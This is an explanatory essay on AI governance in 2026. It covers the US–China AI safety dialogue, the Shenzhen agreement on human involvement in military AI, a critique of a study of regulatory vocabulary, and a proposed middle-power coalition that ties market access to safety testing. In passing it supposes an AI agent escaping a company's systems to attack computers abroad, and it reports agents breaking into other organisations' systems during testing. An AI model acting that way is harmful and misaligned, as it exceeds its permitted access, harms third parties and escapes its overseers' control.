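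A joint statement of 22 September 2026 called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither the United States nor China had agreed to such a body by early December.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have instead begun to talk directly. Their teams discussed AI alongside trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

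Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use the dialogue to try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other directly to serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The alerts could be especially valuable because, if an AI agent escaped from a company's systems and began attacking computers abroad, a quick warning could stop the other government from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But a warning also reveals what the agent can do, so each side has a reason to delay it.

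The main reported result of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Bessent described it in two ways in one interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version would let a system choose individual targets once a person had approved the operation.

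VOA reported that neither version appeared in a written statement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described Xi's position more generally, saying that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions but is less specific. Neither government can easily see how the other's military software works.

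A requirement for human involvement can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Rivals can restrict trade and still exchange warnings, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But the restrictions make it unlikely that either government will soon show the other its best models, and a joint limit on the pace of development would probably require them to do so.

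### Whether governments are regulating the same thing

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed in September to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A shared term may mean little if each government applies it to something different. Guo and Zhang argue that this has already happened with "safety", which appears alongside different terms in EU, American and Chinese policy texts.

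Guo and Zhang also looked for terms with strong links to other well-connected terms, which they treat as the working core of each regulatory system. In the EU these were conformity assessment, quality management and the independent bodies that certify products. In the United States they were areas of use, particularly education, employment and finance. In China they concerned AI-generated content and how companies label it. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU regulates AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve and China as infrastructure to keep stable.

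One account of the differences between Washington and Beijing calls them "structural incommensurability". Officials can understand each other's texts, but the same word sets off different procedures in each system, so technical adjustments alone cannot bring the two into line. On this view, more goodwill between the governments would not be enough either.

There is much less evidence for the United States than for the EU. The software counted which words appear together by moving a 15-word window through the texts one word at a time, so a single use of a word falls in 15 successive windows.

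| | Word tied most closely to "safety" | Windows containing that word | Windows that also contain "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 975 | 715 |
| United States | Robustness | 15 | 14 |
| China | Stability | 135 | 128 |

The American result appears to rest on one use of "robustness", probably in a sentence that also mentioned safety. "Reliability", the second-closest word, has the same problem. The Chinese result could come from as few as nine uses. Only the link between safety and health in the EU has broad support in these data, and it is unsurprising in a law that treats AI partly as a product.

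Governments with different systems have often agreed on technical matters, and that record is a better test of the claim. The Montreal Protocol set quantities for listed chemicals, and a tonne of a chemical is the same in any legal system. American and Chinese airlines follow common international rules on air traffic, although their governments have very different ideas about the state. In AI, the joint tests involved institutes from Europe, Asia and Africa. Chinese, American and European standards bodies have also voted on shared ISO terminology.

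Other cases support Guo and Zhang. For example, the European Commission would not accept the international standard for AI management systems in place of the AI Act's own rules, because the two had different purposes. Governments seem to agree more easily on a text that names something anyone can measure than on one that refers to what a law is meant to protect. A joint commitment could therefore specify the test, the number of attempts and the form of the results, and leave each government to decide what a failure means under its own law. Guo and Zhang recommend better ways of translating between systems, and a shared test result could be one.

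### Access to markets as leverage

Governments without frontier developers can still decide what companies may sell. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for "middle powers", countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members would make access to their combined markets depend on common safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and agree on a programme and red lines for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

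Governments could have much more influence over AI developers by acting together. Suppose each of six markets supplies 4 percent of a developer's revenue, and a common test would cost 5 percent of that revenue. The developer would leave any one market rather than run the test, but it would comply if two or more required it. It would still refuse a long delay that cost 30 percent, because all six markets together supply only 24 percent. Market access is therefore better suited to obtaining tests and audits than to slowing development.

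The EU's market is much larger than South Africa's, and the AI Act already sets conditions for selling there. The coalition could use the EU's Code of Practice as a starting point. The other members would add revenue and make it harder for the United States to single out Europe for retaliation. Members would not need identical laws, which matters because India has favoured lighter regulation than Brazil. World trade rules generally allow safety requirements that treat foreign and domestic products alike, though a dispute could take years.

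A coalition of buyers also faces its own cooperation problem. A country that excludes a leading model deprives its hospitals, companies and army of a tool that competitors elsewhere can use. A developer could offer one government early access or a new data centre in return for an exemption, and each exemption would make the other members less willing to exclude the model. The threat of exclusion is most believable if members can still use another good model that has passed the tests.

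Some participants in a June 2026 discussion in Ottawa doubted that middle powers had enough leverage. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. The United States, according to the same article, had just halted the release of an Anthropic model. Another participant had heard from employees of American developers who wanted middle powers to act because they did not trust the US government to. Those employees could tell a coalition what to test, but they do not control their companies' sales.

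A Brookings commentary offers a more cautious version, arguing that a collective effort is crucial but "should remain modest". It recommends that middle powers focus on critical and regulated uses, where they can preserve some choice and bargaining power. Governments could begin by requiring common tests for models used in power grids, hospitals and public services. Refusing a model for these uses would harm the country less than a general ban, and regulators in those fields can already reject unsafe products.

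In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates in middle powers should shift their focus from global governance to national interests. An advocate who asks voters to give up useful technology for the world's benefit may well lose influence over everything else. But the two aims partly overlap, since a country that depends on foreign models has its own reasons to know whether they are safe.

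A market rule applies most naturally to products, and this limitation is harder to overcome. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems while the companies were testing the agents, so a ban on selling untested models would not have prevented the break-ins. Audits would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, which developers would resist more strongly. Border controls also cannot stop people from downloading a model whose weights are already public.

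Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposes working through the G20, where Britain holds the presidency, but says this would need the support of the United States and China. A coalition at Geneva could start without them. In early December, with about six months left, there was too little time for a complete treaty but enough to agree on a common test for a few critical uses, a shared format for the results and a date for applying them. The EU could enforce part of this under existing law, and other governments could write the same test into their purchasing contracts.
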